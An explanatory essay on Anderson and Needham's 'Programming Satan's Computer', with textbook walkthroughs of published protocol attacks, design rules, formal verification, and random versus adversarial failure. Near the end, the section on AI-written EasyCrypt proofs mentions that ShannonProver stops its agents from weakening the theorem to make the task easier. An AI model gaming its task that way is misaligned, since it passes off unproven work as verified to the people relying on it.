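# "Programming Satan's Computer": Anderson and Needham on random and adversarial failure

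## How short protocols fail when an adversary controls the network

*Programming Satan's Computer* is a 1995 paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, computer scientists at the University of Cambridge. It is about designing cryptographic protocols, which are short fixed exchanges of messages, partly encrypted, that identify parties, set up keys or authorise transactions. It appears on pages 426 to 440 of *Computer Science Today*, an anthology edited by Jan van Leeuwen and published as volume 1000 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. "Satan's computer" is Anderson and Needham's name for a machine or network under an adversary's control, which fails when and how it suits the adversary. "Murphy's computer" is the ordinary kind, whose faults occur by chance.

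By 1995 cash machines, pay-per-view television, prepayment electricity meters and the GSM telephone network all depended on cryptography. Their protocols were only about two to five messages long, but designers kept getting them wrong. Anderson had surveyed failures in banking systems and, with a colleague, in electricity meters. The great majority came from blunders in design and management, not from clever opponents breaking the cipher, as outsiders tend to assume. In one meter system, customers bought a token at a shop and took it home to the meter. The designers had protected the value on the token but not the tariff code, so a forger could set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour and keep a meter running almost for ever.

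That designer protected the wrong thing, but Anderson and Needham were more interested in systems that failed even though their designers protected the right things and nobody broke the ciphers.

### Notation, cast and adversary

Encryption uses a key K to turn a readable message M into ciphertext, usually written {M}K. In shared-key encryption, both parties use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. In public-key encryption, each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that party, and a private key, which is the only key that can decrypt it. Public-key operations take a lot of computation, so engineers use them chiefly to send a fresh shared key to someone far away (Paulson 2022, *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*), and use shared-key encryption for long messages.

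The parties to a protocol are called principals. Alice wants to communicate with Bob, sometimes with the help of Sam, a server they both trust. The network belongs to Charlie, whom nobody should trust. The names stand for machines as often as for people. In satellite television, for example, Alice is the subscriber's smartcard, Bob is the decoder and Sam is the broadcaster. Charlie is either a tampered chip inside the decoder or a PC that a hacker has connected between the decoder and the card.

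Kas is the key Alice shares with Sam, and Kbs is the key Bob shares with Sam. Kab is a session key, a secret key meant for one conversation between Alice and Bob and for a limited time. Na is a nonce, a number that Alice uses once as a challenge, and Ta is a timestamp from her clock. Both are meant to show that a message is fresh, which means that it was made for the present run of the protocol and is not a replay of an old message.

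Charlie can read, block, alter and replay every message, and can send his own in anyone's name. This assumption goes back to Needham and Schroeder's *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978). They granted that it might seem extreme, but called it the only safe one for this kind of design. *Cryptography is Hard* (2015), a blog essay, describes it in everyday terms as handing each message you send to your enemy for delivery, and expecting to receive every message from the enemy's hand.

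Satellite broadcasters learned that it was realistic to assume an adversary controls the network. When a subscriber stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a signal over the air telling the decoder to disable the subscriber's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked only this message, which they could identify because it was unencrypted. According to Anderson and Needham, this and similar attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

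Charlie's only limitation is that he cannot break the cipher. This simplification is deliberate, because no protocol could be secure if encryption failed, as Paulson points out, and the attacks of interest here work without breaking it.

### A cipher that held and a design that failed

One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to keep paying out limited sums at night, while its mainframes were busy with batch processing. The machines had to check PINs without contacting the mainframes. So the bank encrypted each customer's PIN, wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip beside the account number, and gave every cash machine a copy of the key.

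A criminal with access to a card-encoding machine found that he could change the account number on his own card to someone else's and leave his own encrypted PIN on the strip. The cash machine decrypted the PIN, matched it to the one he typed and paid him from the victim's account. He taught the trick to others. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bad publicity forced the bank to move to fully online processing.

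The attack worked without anyone decrypting a PIN. The encryption kept each PIN secret, as the bank intended, but the bank also needed proof that the PIN belonged to the account, and nothing on the card provided it. Interbank standards call for encrypting the account number together with the PIN, so that a changed account number no longer matches the encrypted value, but the bank's system predated those standards.

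### The Wide Mouthed Frog

With a card the criminal works offline, on an object in his hand. On a network he can also work with time, and the Wide Mouthed Frog protocol shows how. Michael Burrows devised it, and he, Martín Abadi and Needham published it in 1989 as an example rather than a design for real use. Alice picks a session key and Sam passes it on to Bob:

```
1.  A → S:  {Ta, B, Kab}Kas
2.  S → B:  {Ts, A, Kab}Kbs
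```

Alice first sends Sam a timestamp, Bob's name and the new key, all encrypted under the key she shares with Sam. Sam decrypts the message, checks that the time is recent, and encrypts the key again for Bob with a timestamp of his own. Bob accepts the key if Sam's timestamp falls within a set window. The scheme is attractive because session keys expire by themselves and Sam can shut out a disloyal employee by deleting one key.

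The protocol is vulnerable because Sam replaces Alice's time with his own, and because the message he sends has the same layout as the one he receives: a time, a name and a key. Charlie can therefore send Sam's output back to him. Below, C(B) means Charlie posing as Bob, either sending in Bob's name or intercepting what Sam meant for Bob.

```
3.  C(B) → S:  {Ts, A, Kab}Kbs
4.  S → C(A):  {Ts', B, Kab}Kas
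5.  C(A) → S:  {Ts', B, Kab}Kas
6.  S → C(B):  {Ts'', A, Kab}Kbs
```

At step 3, Sam receives what looks like a request from Bob to share a key with Alice, and replies with a new timestamp. At step 5, the same key comes back as a request from Alice. Each round makes the key look newly issued, and Charlie can continue for as long as he likes without being able to read any of the messages.

Stricter clock checks don't help much. Clark (1996) examines the options in *Attacking Authentication Protocols*. If Bob rejects any message whose timestamp is not later than that of the last message he received from Sam, he will catch a simple replay of message 2. If Sam applies the same rule to his clients, he will catch a simple replay of message 1. The loop still works under both rules because each message in it has a later timestamp than the one before.

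How much harm this does depends on the application. Anderson and Needham imagine users who run the protocol on smartcards, which then pass the session key unencrypted to ordinary software that does most of the work. Charlie records an encrypted conversation and keeps its key valid until he can steal one of the cards. By then, Alice and Bob may have grown careless with the cards. They destroyed the text and the key, and the timestamps expired long ago, so they have good reason to think the conversation can't be recovered.

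In Anderson and Needham's repair, Sam keeps a list of all recent keys and timestamps so that he recognises a key he has already handled. A label inside the encryption marking each message as a request or a delivery would also break the loop, because Sam could then reject his own deliveries.

### The Woo-Lam login

Timestamps need clocks that agree. The common alternative is challenge and response, in which Bob sends a fresh random number and Alice proves who she is by encrypting it. Banks and companies issued pocket calculators for this purpose. The login screen showed a seven-digit challenge, the user typed it into the calculator with a PIN, and the calculator displayed the seven-digit answer. The method is simple and robust when there is one computer to log on to, but difficulties begin when an organisation has many computers and wants to keep all the calculators' keys on a single server.

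Thomas Woo and Simon Lam published a protocol for that situation in 1992. Bob's machine holds no key of Alice's and has to ask Sam whether her answer is right:

```
1.  A → B:  A
2.  B → A:  Nb
3.  A → B:  {Nb}Kas
4.  B → S:  {A, {Nb}Kas}Kbs
5.  S → B:  {Nb}Kbs
```

Alice gives her name, Bob sends a nonce, and Alice returns it encrypted under her key. Bob can't read that, so he forwards it to Sam with Alice's name. Sam looks up Alice's key, decrypts the nonce and returns it under Bob's key. If Bob sees his own nonce again, he concludes that Alice is there.

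Message 5 doesn't identify which of Bob's requests Sam is answering. Bob can match the answer to a request only by its timing, which Charlie controls. *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1994) describes the attack, which works even if Alice is offline throughout. Charlie, who has his own account, starts two logins with Bob at about the same time, one as himself and one as Alice. Bob issues a nonce for each. Charlie intercepts the nonce meant for Alice and encrypts it under his own key, Kcs. He sends the result to Bob as the response for his own login, and sends arbitrary data for Alice's.

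Bob now sends Sam two queries. Sam decrypts the rubbish and gets a number that matches nothing. He decrypts Charlie's answer, gets the nonce that Bob had issued for Alice, and returns it encrypted under Bob's key. Bob finds Alice's nonce in one of the two replies and lets "Alice" in, even though every decryption in the exchange was correct.

Abadi and Needham repaired the protocol by putting the name into Sam's reply, so that message 5 became {A, Nb}Kbs. In the attack, Sam would now return Charlie's name with Alice's nonce, and Bob would see that they don't match. Woo and Lam agreed about the flaw when Abadi and Needham contacted them.

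It was not always enough. Sam still has no idea which machine Alice means to log on to. Charlie can entice her to log on to *his* machine, start a login with Bob in her name, and pass Bob's challenge to her as if it were his own. She encrypts it, and he hands the answer to Bob. So Anderson and Needham put Bob's name in as well:

```
3.  A → B:  {B, Nb}Kas
4.  B → S:  A, {B, Nb}Kas
5.  S → B:  {Nb, A}Kbs
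```

If Alice thinks she is logging on to Charlie, she will write Charlie's name in her answer, so nobody can use it to get into Bob's machine.

The half-repaired version had another flaw, which Clark and Jacob (1997), in *A Survey of Authentication Protocol Literature*, describe for a protocol of the same form. Charlie claims to be Alice, receives the nonce and returns it unencrypted. Bob can't tell that it is unencrypted, since he could never read Alice's answers. He encrypts Alice's name and the nonce under Kbs as his question to Sam. Charlie intercepts the question and sends it back to Bob, who takes it for Sam's reply because it looks exactly like one. Woo and Lam had assumed that principals notice when their own messages come back to them, but Clark and Jacob would rather have that check in the protocol itself. The final version above prevents this attack because Bob no longer encrypts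 his question.

Anderson and Needham add that all this might be overkill in some applications, because someone who can manipulate the network to this extent could wait for Alice to log on and then take over her session.

### Needham-Schroeder and the person in the middle

The third protocol is one of Needham's own, from the 1978 paper with Michael Schroeder, and it uses public keys. The full version has seven messages, four of which only fetch the keys. If Alice and Bob already have each other's public keys, Ka and Kb, three remain:

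```
1.  A → B:  {Na, A}Kb
2.  B → A:  {Na, Nb}Ka
3.  A → B:  {Nb}Kb
```

The protocol seems sound because only Bob can read message 1, so when Na comes back, Alice knows he is there. Only Alice can read message 2, so when Nb comes back, Bob knows she is there. By this reasoning, they end up sharing two secret numbers, which they can quote in later messages to prove their identities.

Gavin Lowe, at Oxford, found the flaw. In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (1995), Lowe let the intruder be an ordinary user of the network, with his own public key, to whom other users may wish to talk. The attack can start only if Alice chooses to open a session with the intruder, Charlie. She may do so without knowing he is dishonest, because he may run a service she has no reason to suspect, or may have broken into the computer of someone she deals with.

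```
1.  A → C:     {Na, A}Kc
2.  C(A) → B:  {Na, A}Kb
3.  B → C(A):  {Na, Nb}Ka
4.  C → A:     {Na, Nb}Ka
5.  A → C:     {Nb}Kc
6.  C(A) → B:  {Nb}Kb
```

Alice greets Charlie in the normal way, sending her nonce encrypted with his key. Charlie decrypts the greeting, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it on, so Bob believes Alice is calling. Bob replies with her nonce and his own, Nb, encrypted with Alice's key. Charlie can't read the reply, so he intercepts it and forwards it to Alice unchanged. Alice expects a reply from Charlie containing her nonce, so she takes Nb for Charlie's nonce and returns it to him encrypted with his key. Charlie decrypts Nb and uses it to finish the run with Bob.

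Alice has made no mistake, since she meant to talk to Charlie and did. Bob is the one deceived, and Charlie now holds both of the numbers that were meant to prove identity. Lowe notes that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can quote them to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. In a later paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe used a program that searches through the possible runs of a protocol, and confirmed that this one assures Alice that Bob took part but gives Bob no such assurance about her.

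A chess player can do well against a grandmaster by post by playing two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other, and copying each one's moves to the other. Anderson and Needham credit the mathematician John Conway with this observation and call the analogous attack on the protocol a "middleperson attack".

Lowe's correction stops the attack by adding Bob's name to the second message, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}Ka. Charlie can still forward this message at step 4, but Alice expects a reply from Charlie, so she stops when she finds Bob's name inside. Charlie can't change the name because he can't decrypt the message, and he can't compose a substitute because he doesn't yet know Nb.

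Omitting the name here is odd because Needham and Schroeder understood the danger. In the same paper, they explain that the server's reply to Alice in the shared-key protocol has to include Bob's name, since otherwise an intruder could alter her request and connect her to someone else.

### Why nobody noticed

Seventeen years passed between Needham and Schroeder's paper and Lowe's attack. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco's public-key protocol let Bob impersonate Alice by reusing a key she had signed. Abadi noticed the flaw in 1994, twelve years after the protocol appeared by Anderson and Needham's count. (They date it to 1982; Lowe lists the paper under 1981, which would make it thirteen.) The flaw in the Woo-Lam login went unnoticed for about two years.

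The flaws took a long time to find even though researchers had examined the protocols. Denning and Sacco had found a fault in Needham and Schroeder's shared-key protocol, in the same paper in which they proposed their own. Lowe observes that an incorrect proof of the public-key protocol had even been published. The protocols were also short. In a companion paper, *Robustness principles for public key protocols*, Anderson and Needham write that a programmer can usually find the mistakes in an ordinary program of three to five lines "by staring at it for a while".

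In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham attribute these failures to the hostile opponent. Someone checking an ordinary program follows what the machine will do, line by line. A protocol runs on a network that Charlie controls, which they call "possibly the most obstructive computer which one could build". The three lines of Needham-Schroeder work when they run once, in order, between two honest parties. They also have to hold up when Charlie has two runs going at once and uses a message from one as the answer in the other. The three lines don't show this interaction, and trying the protocol out won't reveal it either. Needham and Schroeder had warned at the end of their 1978 paper that such protocols were prone to very subtle errors "unlikely to be detected in normal operation". A reviewer can check for known mistakes, but "it is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil",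 as Anderson and Needham put it, and the next attack may be of a kind that nobody has thought of.

Anderson and Needham also blame efforts to save computing time. Encryption took computing time, so designers shortened the encrypted parts by leaving out the names of principals. This goes against the paper's Explicitness Principle, under which designers should state such things openly. For example, Clark and Jacob reproduce a series of five protocols by Woo and Lam. The first has both names and the nonce inside every encrypted message, and each later one leaves something out. The last drops Alice's name from Sam's reply, which yields the protocol that Charlie can defeat with two logins. On an honest network the name was redundant, since Bob could tell from the nonce alone which login Sam was answering.

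## What the paper recommends: stated assumptions, design rules and formal proof

*Programming Satan's Computer* recommends both formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving or refuting that a design has a stated property, and design rules drawn from past failures. Anderson and Needham regard the two as complementary and put explicitness above both. Many summaries present the paper simply as a call for formal methods. Needham had no reason to belittle these methods, since he had helped invent the leading one of the day.

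### BAN logic

The BAN logic is named after Burrows, Abadi and Needham, who published it in 1989. An analyst writes down what each principal believes at the start, then uses a short list of rules to work out what each may believe after every message. Anderson and Needham quote two of the rules. Under the first, if Bob believes he shares a key with Sam and sees a message encrypted under it, he may believe that Sam once said what the message contains. Under the second, if Bob also believes the message is fresh, he may believe that Sam still believes its contents.

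For example, in the second message of the Wide Mouthed Frog protocol, {Ts, A, Kab}Kbs, Sam passes Alice's session key to Bob. The analyst first has to turn these fields into a statement, roughly "Kab is a good key for talking to Alice". The rule about keys lets Bob conclude that Sam once said this, possibly years ago. If the timestamp falls inside Bob's window, the rule about freshness lets him conclude that Sam believes it now.

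Bob still has no reason to use the key unless he trusts Sam about keys and Sam trusts Alice, who chose this one. Abadi and Needham note that people often find such trust in a user unacceptable, because a good key has to be secret, unpredictable and never used before. The logic can't establish whether trusting Alice is acceptable, but an analyst who uses it has to write the assumption down.

The same protocol shows how much can depend on an unwritten assumption. When Charlie sends Sam's message back to him, Sam sees that it is under the key he shares with Bob and concludes from the rule about keys that Bob said it, although Sam said it himself. Clark words the rule more carefully, saying that the message comes from the other party "or from you!" Without those words, the reasoning holds only if principals recognise their own messages, and nothing in the Wide Mouthed Frog's messages helps Sam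 do that.

Anderson and Needham judged that most of the gains from formal methods come early. The BAN logic was very simple and could not handle some protocols, yet analysts had found more flaws with it than with any of its successors. Richer logics had mixed success. Some had inconsistent axioms, and others gave the analyst a hundred rules to choose from instead of ten, which made the computation very hard. They also found that most of the work was in formalising the protocol. After that, a bug was usually obvious, so they suspected that the logic helped as much by making people think clearly as by its mathematics.

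Abadi and Needham give an example of their own mistake. The first protocol in the BAN paper was by Dave Otway and Owen Rees, and the three inventors of the logic were, by their own account, "rather bold" in assigning meanings to the protocol's messages. As a result, they suggested that one piece of encryption was unnecessary. Wenbo Mao and Colin Boyd later explained that it was essential because it tied a nonce to the names of Alice and Bob, which the nonce stood in for later in the protocol. The inventors had made the mistake when translating the messages into the logic, before applying any of its rules.

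### Eleven rules of thumb

The design rules, or robustness principles, are the other half of the advice. Anderson and Needham list eleven, in no particular order. They fall into four groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| Knowing what the design is for | State the security goals and assumptions. Know whether each encryption is there for secrecy, authenticity, binding or pseudorandom numbers. |
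| Making messages unambiguous | Take care over how you establish the order of messages and which belong together. Name a principal whose identity matters to the meaning. Include enough redundancy. Distinguish one run of the protocol from another. |
| Knowing the algorithm | Examine what you assume about the cipher. Don't infer that someone who signs encrypted data knows what it contains. Don't confuse decryption with signature. |
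| Expecting trouble from other parties | Don't rely on the secrecy of other people's secrets. Don't let the opponent use you as an oracle. |

The bank cards, the Wide Mouthed Frog and the Woo-Lam login account for several of these. Others come from stranger failures.

Redundancy means predictable content that lets a recipient tell a real message from a random string. In their companion paper on public-key protocols, Anderson and Needham examine ISO 11166, a banking standard in which a signed message carried a key, eight control bits and a 56-bit counter. The standard told recipients to accept any count higher than the last one and to send a notice confirming it. If an attacker could intercept that notice, the counter provided only one bit of redundancy, too little to stop a forger from finding an acceptable count by trying random signatures.

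The rules about algorithms draw on an attack that Anderson and Needham had found. Suppose Alice encrypts a message M with Bob's RSA public key and then signs the result. RSA encryption raises M to a power e and keeps the remainder after division by a large number n, giving M^e mod n. Bob chooses a message M′ that suits him better. Because he knows the factors of n, he can find an x for which M′^x = M (mod n), which was feasible with the 500- to 600-bit numbers of the time. He then registers a new public key with the power xe. Under that key, M′ encrypts to M′^(xe) = M^e (mod n), the same string Alice signed, so Bob can tell a judge that she signed M′.

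The more complex verification tools, which were designed to model the properties of algorithms, could not deal with this attack. The BAN logic does not model those properties, but an analyst using it could not have concluded that Alice had signed M.

An oracle, in this context, is a party whom the opponent can induce to perform a secret operation for him. In a scheme by Tatebayashi, Matsuzaki and Newman, Alice and Bob each choose a random number, cube it modulo N and send it to Sam, who alone can take cube roots because he knows the factors of N. Sam sends Alice rA ⊕ rB, where ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit so that combining with rA again removes it. Alice recovers rB, which becomes the session key. Gustavus Simmons noticed that Charlie, with an accomplice called David, could get the same key from a recording of Bob's message:

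```
C → S:  rB³ · rC³  (mod N)
D → S:  rD³        (mod N)
S → C:  (rB · rC) ⊕ rD
```

Charlie knows rD and rC, so he removes rD, divides by rC and gets rB. Sam has taken the cube root of Bob's encrypted secret for him. The attack also works if David is honest but picks predictable numbers.

### Explicitness, and what it costs

Anderson and Needham wondered whether one principle lay behind all eleven rules and explained why formal methods worked. They proposed the Explicitness Principle, which begins, "Robust security is about explicitness." Under it, designers should include in messages any names, types and freshness information that matter. They should also state their starting assumptions, their goals and any property of the algorithm that an attacker could use.

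Anderson and Needham give the example of a smartcard in a satellite-television decoder. A badly designed card would send the decoder a message amounting to "here is a key". A well-designed one would answer the decoder's random challenge and send a key that authorises Mrs Smith to decode the 8 o'clock news on decoder number Z on 15 June 1995. Each detail removes an opportunity for misuse. In one real system, the exchange between card and decoder was the same for every subscriber, so people recorded encrypted programmes and decoded them later with a log that someone with a valid card had posted on the internet. A decoder that checked for its own number and challenge would have rejected the log.

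Abadi and Needham suggest that a designer should be able to write a plain English sentence for each message, and that every element of the sentence should appear in the message. They applied this test to an early version of SSL, Netscape's protocol for secure web connections. To prove her identity to a server, Alice signed only a number that the server had chosen. A dishonest server could therefore give her a number that another server had issued, and use her signature to log in there as Alice. The remedy was for Alice to sign her name, the server's name and the session key along with the number, and Netscape corrected the protocol.

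Explicit messages are longer, which conflicts with another common-sense engineering rule, KISS or "Keep It Simple Stupid". Anderson and Needham answer designers who cut names to save computation by defining optimisation as replacing something that works with "something that almost works, but is cheaper".

A protocol with longer messages may need fewer encryptions, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. In the Otway-Rees protocol, Alice and Bob each encrypted a nonce together with both names so that the nonce could later represent the names. Abadi and Needham put the names into Sam's reply instead. Alice and Bob could then send their nonces unencrypted, and the protocol became more efficient and easier to understand.

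### Denning-Sacco: one rule kept, another broken

The companion paper's first principle is "Sign before encrypting", which would have prevented Bob's trick with the new public key. Denning and Sacco's protocol obeys it and fails anyway. Alice first asks Sam for two certificates, CertA and CertB, in which he vouches for her public key and for Bob's. She then sends both to Bob with a signed and encrypted package, in which Ka⁻¹ is the private key she signs with:

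```
A → B:  CertA, CertB, {{Ta, Kab}Ka⁻¹}Kb
```

Alice signs a timestamp and a session key, then encrypts the signed package so that only Bob can open it. This time Bob is the cheat and Charlie the victim. Bob removes the outer encryption, leaves the signature intact and encrypts the package again with Charlie's public key:

```
B → C:  CertA, CertC, {{Ta, Kab}Ka⁻¹}Kc
```

Charlie finds a recent timestamp and a key with Alice's genuine signature, so he believes the message is from her. Until the timestamp expires, Bob can impersonate Alice and read whatever Charlie sends her encrypted under Kab.

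Anderson and Needham defend signing before encrypting by comparing it to ordinary correspondence, in which people sign a letter and then put it in an envelope, but they warn that this order "is not a bill of health". Bob can still take Alice's signed letter out of its envelope and post it to Charlie, because the letter doesn't mention Bob. In Abadi and Needham's repair, Alice signs {A, B, Kab, Ta}, so Charlie would find Bob's name where he expects his own.

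Secure email had the same gap. In *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, Davis (2001) found that every standard in the title accepted simple signing followed by encryption as good practice. This allows an attack Davis calls "surreptitious forwarding". If Alice sends Bob a signed and encrypted note that reads "The deal is off", Bob can re-encrypt the signed note for her next business partner. He can also send her confidential memo to a competitor, and her signature will make her look responsible.

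The history of this gap in the standards also shows the value of being explicit. X.509, a standard for certificates and secure messages, originally encrypted before signing, and Burrows, Abadi and Needham found a flaw in it. In 1990 I'Anson and Mitchell published a sound repair, in which Alice signed before encrypting and included Bob's name in what she signed. Their text explained the repair as a change of order, and the designers of later email standards adopted the order but left out the name. Davis thinks they would have got it right if I'Anson and Mitchell had explained why the name was there.

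Some standards allowed a sender to sign the recipient's name. MOSS, for example, gave Alice the option of signing the message header, but its documentation didn't discuss why she should. Davis argues that the standards' designers had relied on application programmers to know the danger, which might have been realistic ten years earlier but was hopeless by 2001.

### Exceptions to the rules

In 1996, Paul Syverson objected to the design rules in *Limitations on Design Principles for Public Key Protocols*. He presented protocols that broke the rules but appeared secure, and argued that some published attacks were not attacks.

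Anderson and Needham had already written in both 1995 papers that they do not claim their principles are "either necessary or sufficient", only useful, and Abadi and Needham say much the same. A rule isn't necessary if a secure protocol breaks it, and Denning-Sacco shows that obeying a rule isn't sufficient for security. Anderson and Needham add in the companion paper that a weak protocol need not make a whole system insecure, because the system may have other controls.

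That answer is fair, but it means a designer cannot prove a protocol secure by following all eleven rules. The rules work better as questions for a reviewer. For example, if a message leaves out a name, the designer should be able to explain why nobody needs it. The companion paper claims little more than this, reporting that its authors had found the principles helpful in looking for attacks and in teaching students.

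### Did Lowe find a flaw?

Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol works only if Alice chooses to contact a dishonest user. In *Open Issues in Formal Methods for Cryptographic Protocol Analysis*, Meadows argues that Needham and Schroeder meant the protocol for parties who trust each other, and that it is secure as long as they deserve that trust. On this view, the protocol was right for its intended setting, but circumstances have changed because people on the web deal with strangers all the time.

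However, Alice and Bob, the victim, are both honest. Bob is safe only if every other user Alice ever contacts is honest too, which he cannot check. The idea of a dishonest insider also predates 1995. Around 1980, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao developed a formal model in which the intruder can control legitimate members of the system, and Meadows notes that most later analysis builds on it. Abadi's attack on Denning-Sacco starts with a dishonest participant too, and nobody defended that protocol by saying that participants should be honest.

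Shortly before, Abadi and Needham had written that designers usually assume both parties are honestly trying to set up a secure channel, and that a designer who assumes this should state it. By that standard the 1978 protocol was faulty, because either its messages lacked a name or its description lacked an assumption. Adding the name was the better remedy, since it required almost no extra work and removed the need to trust strangers.

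### Proof since 1995

The attack also changed how people did proofs. Lowe's search program, FDR, was a general-purpose model checker, and Meadows credits his use of it with much of the later work on automatic tools. These tools explore protocols in far more detail than belief logics such as BAN. Interest in the logics waned as the tools improved, although a computer can usually get a definite answer from a belief logic. No program can decide the security of every protocol, so the newer tools sometimes run forever or need human help. They also assume a perfect cipher and miss mistakes in the software that implements a protocol.

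Two such tools, Tamarin and ProVerif, are now used in designing major systems. Tamarin helped researchers find a flaw in an early draft of TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, and Apple used it in designing iMessage's PQ3 protocol. Researchers have applied ProVerif to TLS 1.3 and to Signal. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*, for which they surveyed 16 experienced users of such tools between May and July 2026.

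The 16 respondents' answers fit Anderson and Needham's remark that most of the work lies in formalising the protocol. Half said that the lack of a systematic way to check a formal model against the real protocol limited their confidence, and seven had no way to compare the model with the implementation. Of the 12 Tamarin users, eight often or almost always had to write intermediate lemmas by hand to guide the proof. Half of all respondents said that slow verification runs typically hung without output. The sample is small. Most respondents were academics who rated themselves as experts, so beginners probably fare worse.

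Tamarin and ProVerif assume that encryption never fails, so they can't be used to work out how likely an attack is to succeed. EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, lets users prove a limit on that likelihood. The user describes security as a game between an attacker and a program, then replaces the program step by step with simpler ones and proves a limit on how much each step can change the attacker's chance of winning. The computer checks every line of the proof, but people have traditionally had to write them all. For ML-KEM, a recent American standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, the proof took more than ten experts one or two years.

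AI systems can now write many of these proofs. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a human expert writes the specification and the main theorem. One AI agent breaks the theorem into lemmas, and others prove the lemmas by submitting steps to EasyCrypt. Ordinary software works out which known results apply at each point and fills in their details. When an agent gets stuck, the system starts another from an earlier point in the proof and tells it which attempts have failed. The system forbids changes to the theorem and the supplied definitions, so the agents can't make their task easier by weakening the theorem.

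ShannonProver proved the security of ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme used in TLS, in about five hours and for about $420. Ma and colleagues estimate that the original proof took experts a few person-months. For MEE-CBC, an older scheme, ShannonProver took two hours, compared with an estimated few person-weeks for the original proof. Much of this ability comes from the underlying model. Claude Opus 5, working through its ordinary command-line interface, also completed the ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof, in eight hours, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, failed. The search method mattered most on the harder kinds of lemma, where a single agent succeeded in 67% of runs and the system with several agents succeeded in 90%.

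Without repeated feedback from the checker, models do much worse. In *Scratchy*, Ren, Li and Zhang (2026) gave four models one attempt each at 64 EasyCrypt proofs. When the models received a diagram of how the assumptions, program facts and goals depended on one another, EasyCrypt accepted 54 of the 256 answers, or 21.1%. With only a coarse description in words, it accepted 11, or 4.3%. The weaker conditions also left out some source details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagram. But a diagram with its connections shuffled yielded only 24 correct proofs, which suggests that accurate connections mattered as well as the diagram itself.

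EasyCrypt rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it can't check whether the specification describes what people need. In ShannonProver, people still have to check that. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), written during a public dispute with the company Cryspen, reports three bugs in the verified code of Cryspen's library libcrux. According to Symbolic Software, one was in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete, and the other two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM.

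## Random and adversarial failure, and the contrast's place in security engineering

Programmers seldom prove their software correct. They run it, fix what breaks and run it again. This works well when failures happen by chance, but much less well when an opponent chooses them. Anderson and Needham contrast Murphy's computer with Satan's to make this point.

### Where the definition comes from

Anderson and Needham never define Murphy's computer, and they mention Murphy only at the end of their abstract and in the last line of their paper. The name alludes to Murphy's law, which says that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. Just before that last line, they say that ordinary engineering assumes a computer that is "more or less good" and a program that is "probably fairly bad". Murphy's computer therefore seems to be their shorthand for everyday programming and its faults.

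Bruce Schneier gave the sharper definition in *Why Computers Are Insecure* (1999), where he compared security engineering with safety engineering. Safety engineers keep things from failing when random faults occur, which he called programming Murphy's computer, while security engineers have to keep things from failing when an intelligent adversary forces the faults at the worst time and in the worst way. He made the same distinction in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), where he added "random errors and mistakes" to the description of Murphy's computer and said that the adversary makes things fail "again and again".

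The same input triggers a programming mistake every time, whereas a worn-out part fails at random. The same bug can therefore cause a random failure when a user enters that input by accident and an adversarial failure when an attacker enters it deliberately.

### What a small probability is worth

Suppose a program fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is:

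```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If p is one in a million, a customer who uses the program a thousand times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. Over a million uses, the chance is about 63%. A manufacturer can use these odds to work out how many complaints to expect and decide whether the bug is worth fixing.

An adversary who knows which input triggers the failure can cause it in a single use. The bug's rarity slows him only while he is searching for that input. A blind search will take about a million tries on average, but he can then use the same input on every copy of the program. The failure rate of one in a million applies to customers' ordinary use, not to an adversary who chooses his inputs.

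A nonce in the Needham-Schroeder protocol is very unlikely to be produced by chance, but an attacker can still obtain it. If a nonce is 128 bits long, the chance that random corruption produces the right one is about one in 3.4 × 10^38. A machine making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of finding it. In Lowe's attack, Alice decrypts Bob's nonce and sends it to Charlie, so he doesn't have to guess it and a longer nonce would not stop him.

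### Redundancy and worst-case accidents

Engineers who need very small failure probabilities usually get them by duplicating equipment. If each of three computers fails on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But if a power fault disables all three at once on one flight in 100,000, they fail together about ten thousand times as often as calculated, and adding a fourth computer on the same power supply would not reduce that rate.

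An adversary is a shared cause of this kind. If the three computers run the same software, an input that breaks one will break the others. Giving them different software forces him to find three flaws, which takes longer, but he can find them one at a time and use them together.

Accidents can defeat redundancy too. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll (2010), an engineer at Honeywell, observes that safety-critical systems are often allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, while their designers promise to tolerate all "credible" faults. In slides with the same title, Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. A designer may therefore dismiss a fault as not credible because they have never seen it, even though it could occur thousands of times more often than the requirement allows.

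On 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for Space Shuttle mission STS-124, one of the shuttle's four control computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer also disagreed, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed as well. All four computers were working properly. A diode had cracked in a box that sent messages to them, and a cracked diode behaves like a capacitor. Some of the signals therefore had a strength between a 0 and a 1, and each computer read them according to its own threshold.

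Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a fault that shows different symptoms to different observers. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, in which generals have to agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Computer scientists were using imaginary traitors to study faulty machines well before Anderson and Needham wrote "Programming Satan's Computer".

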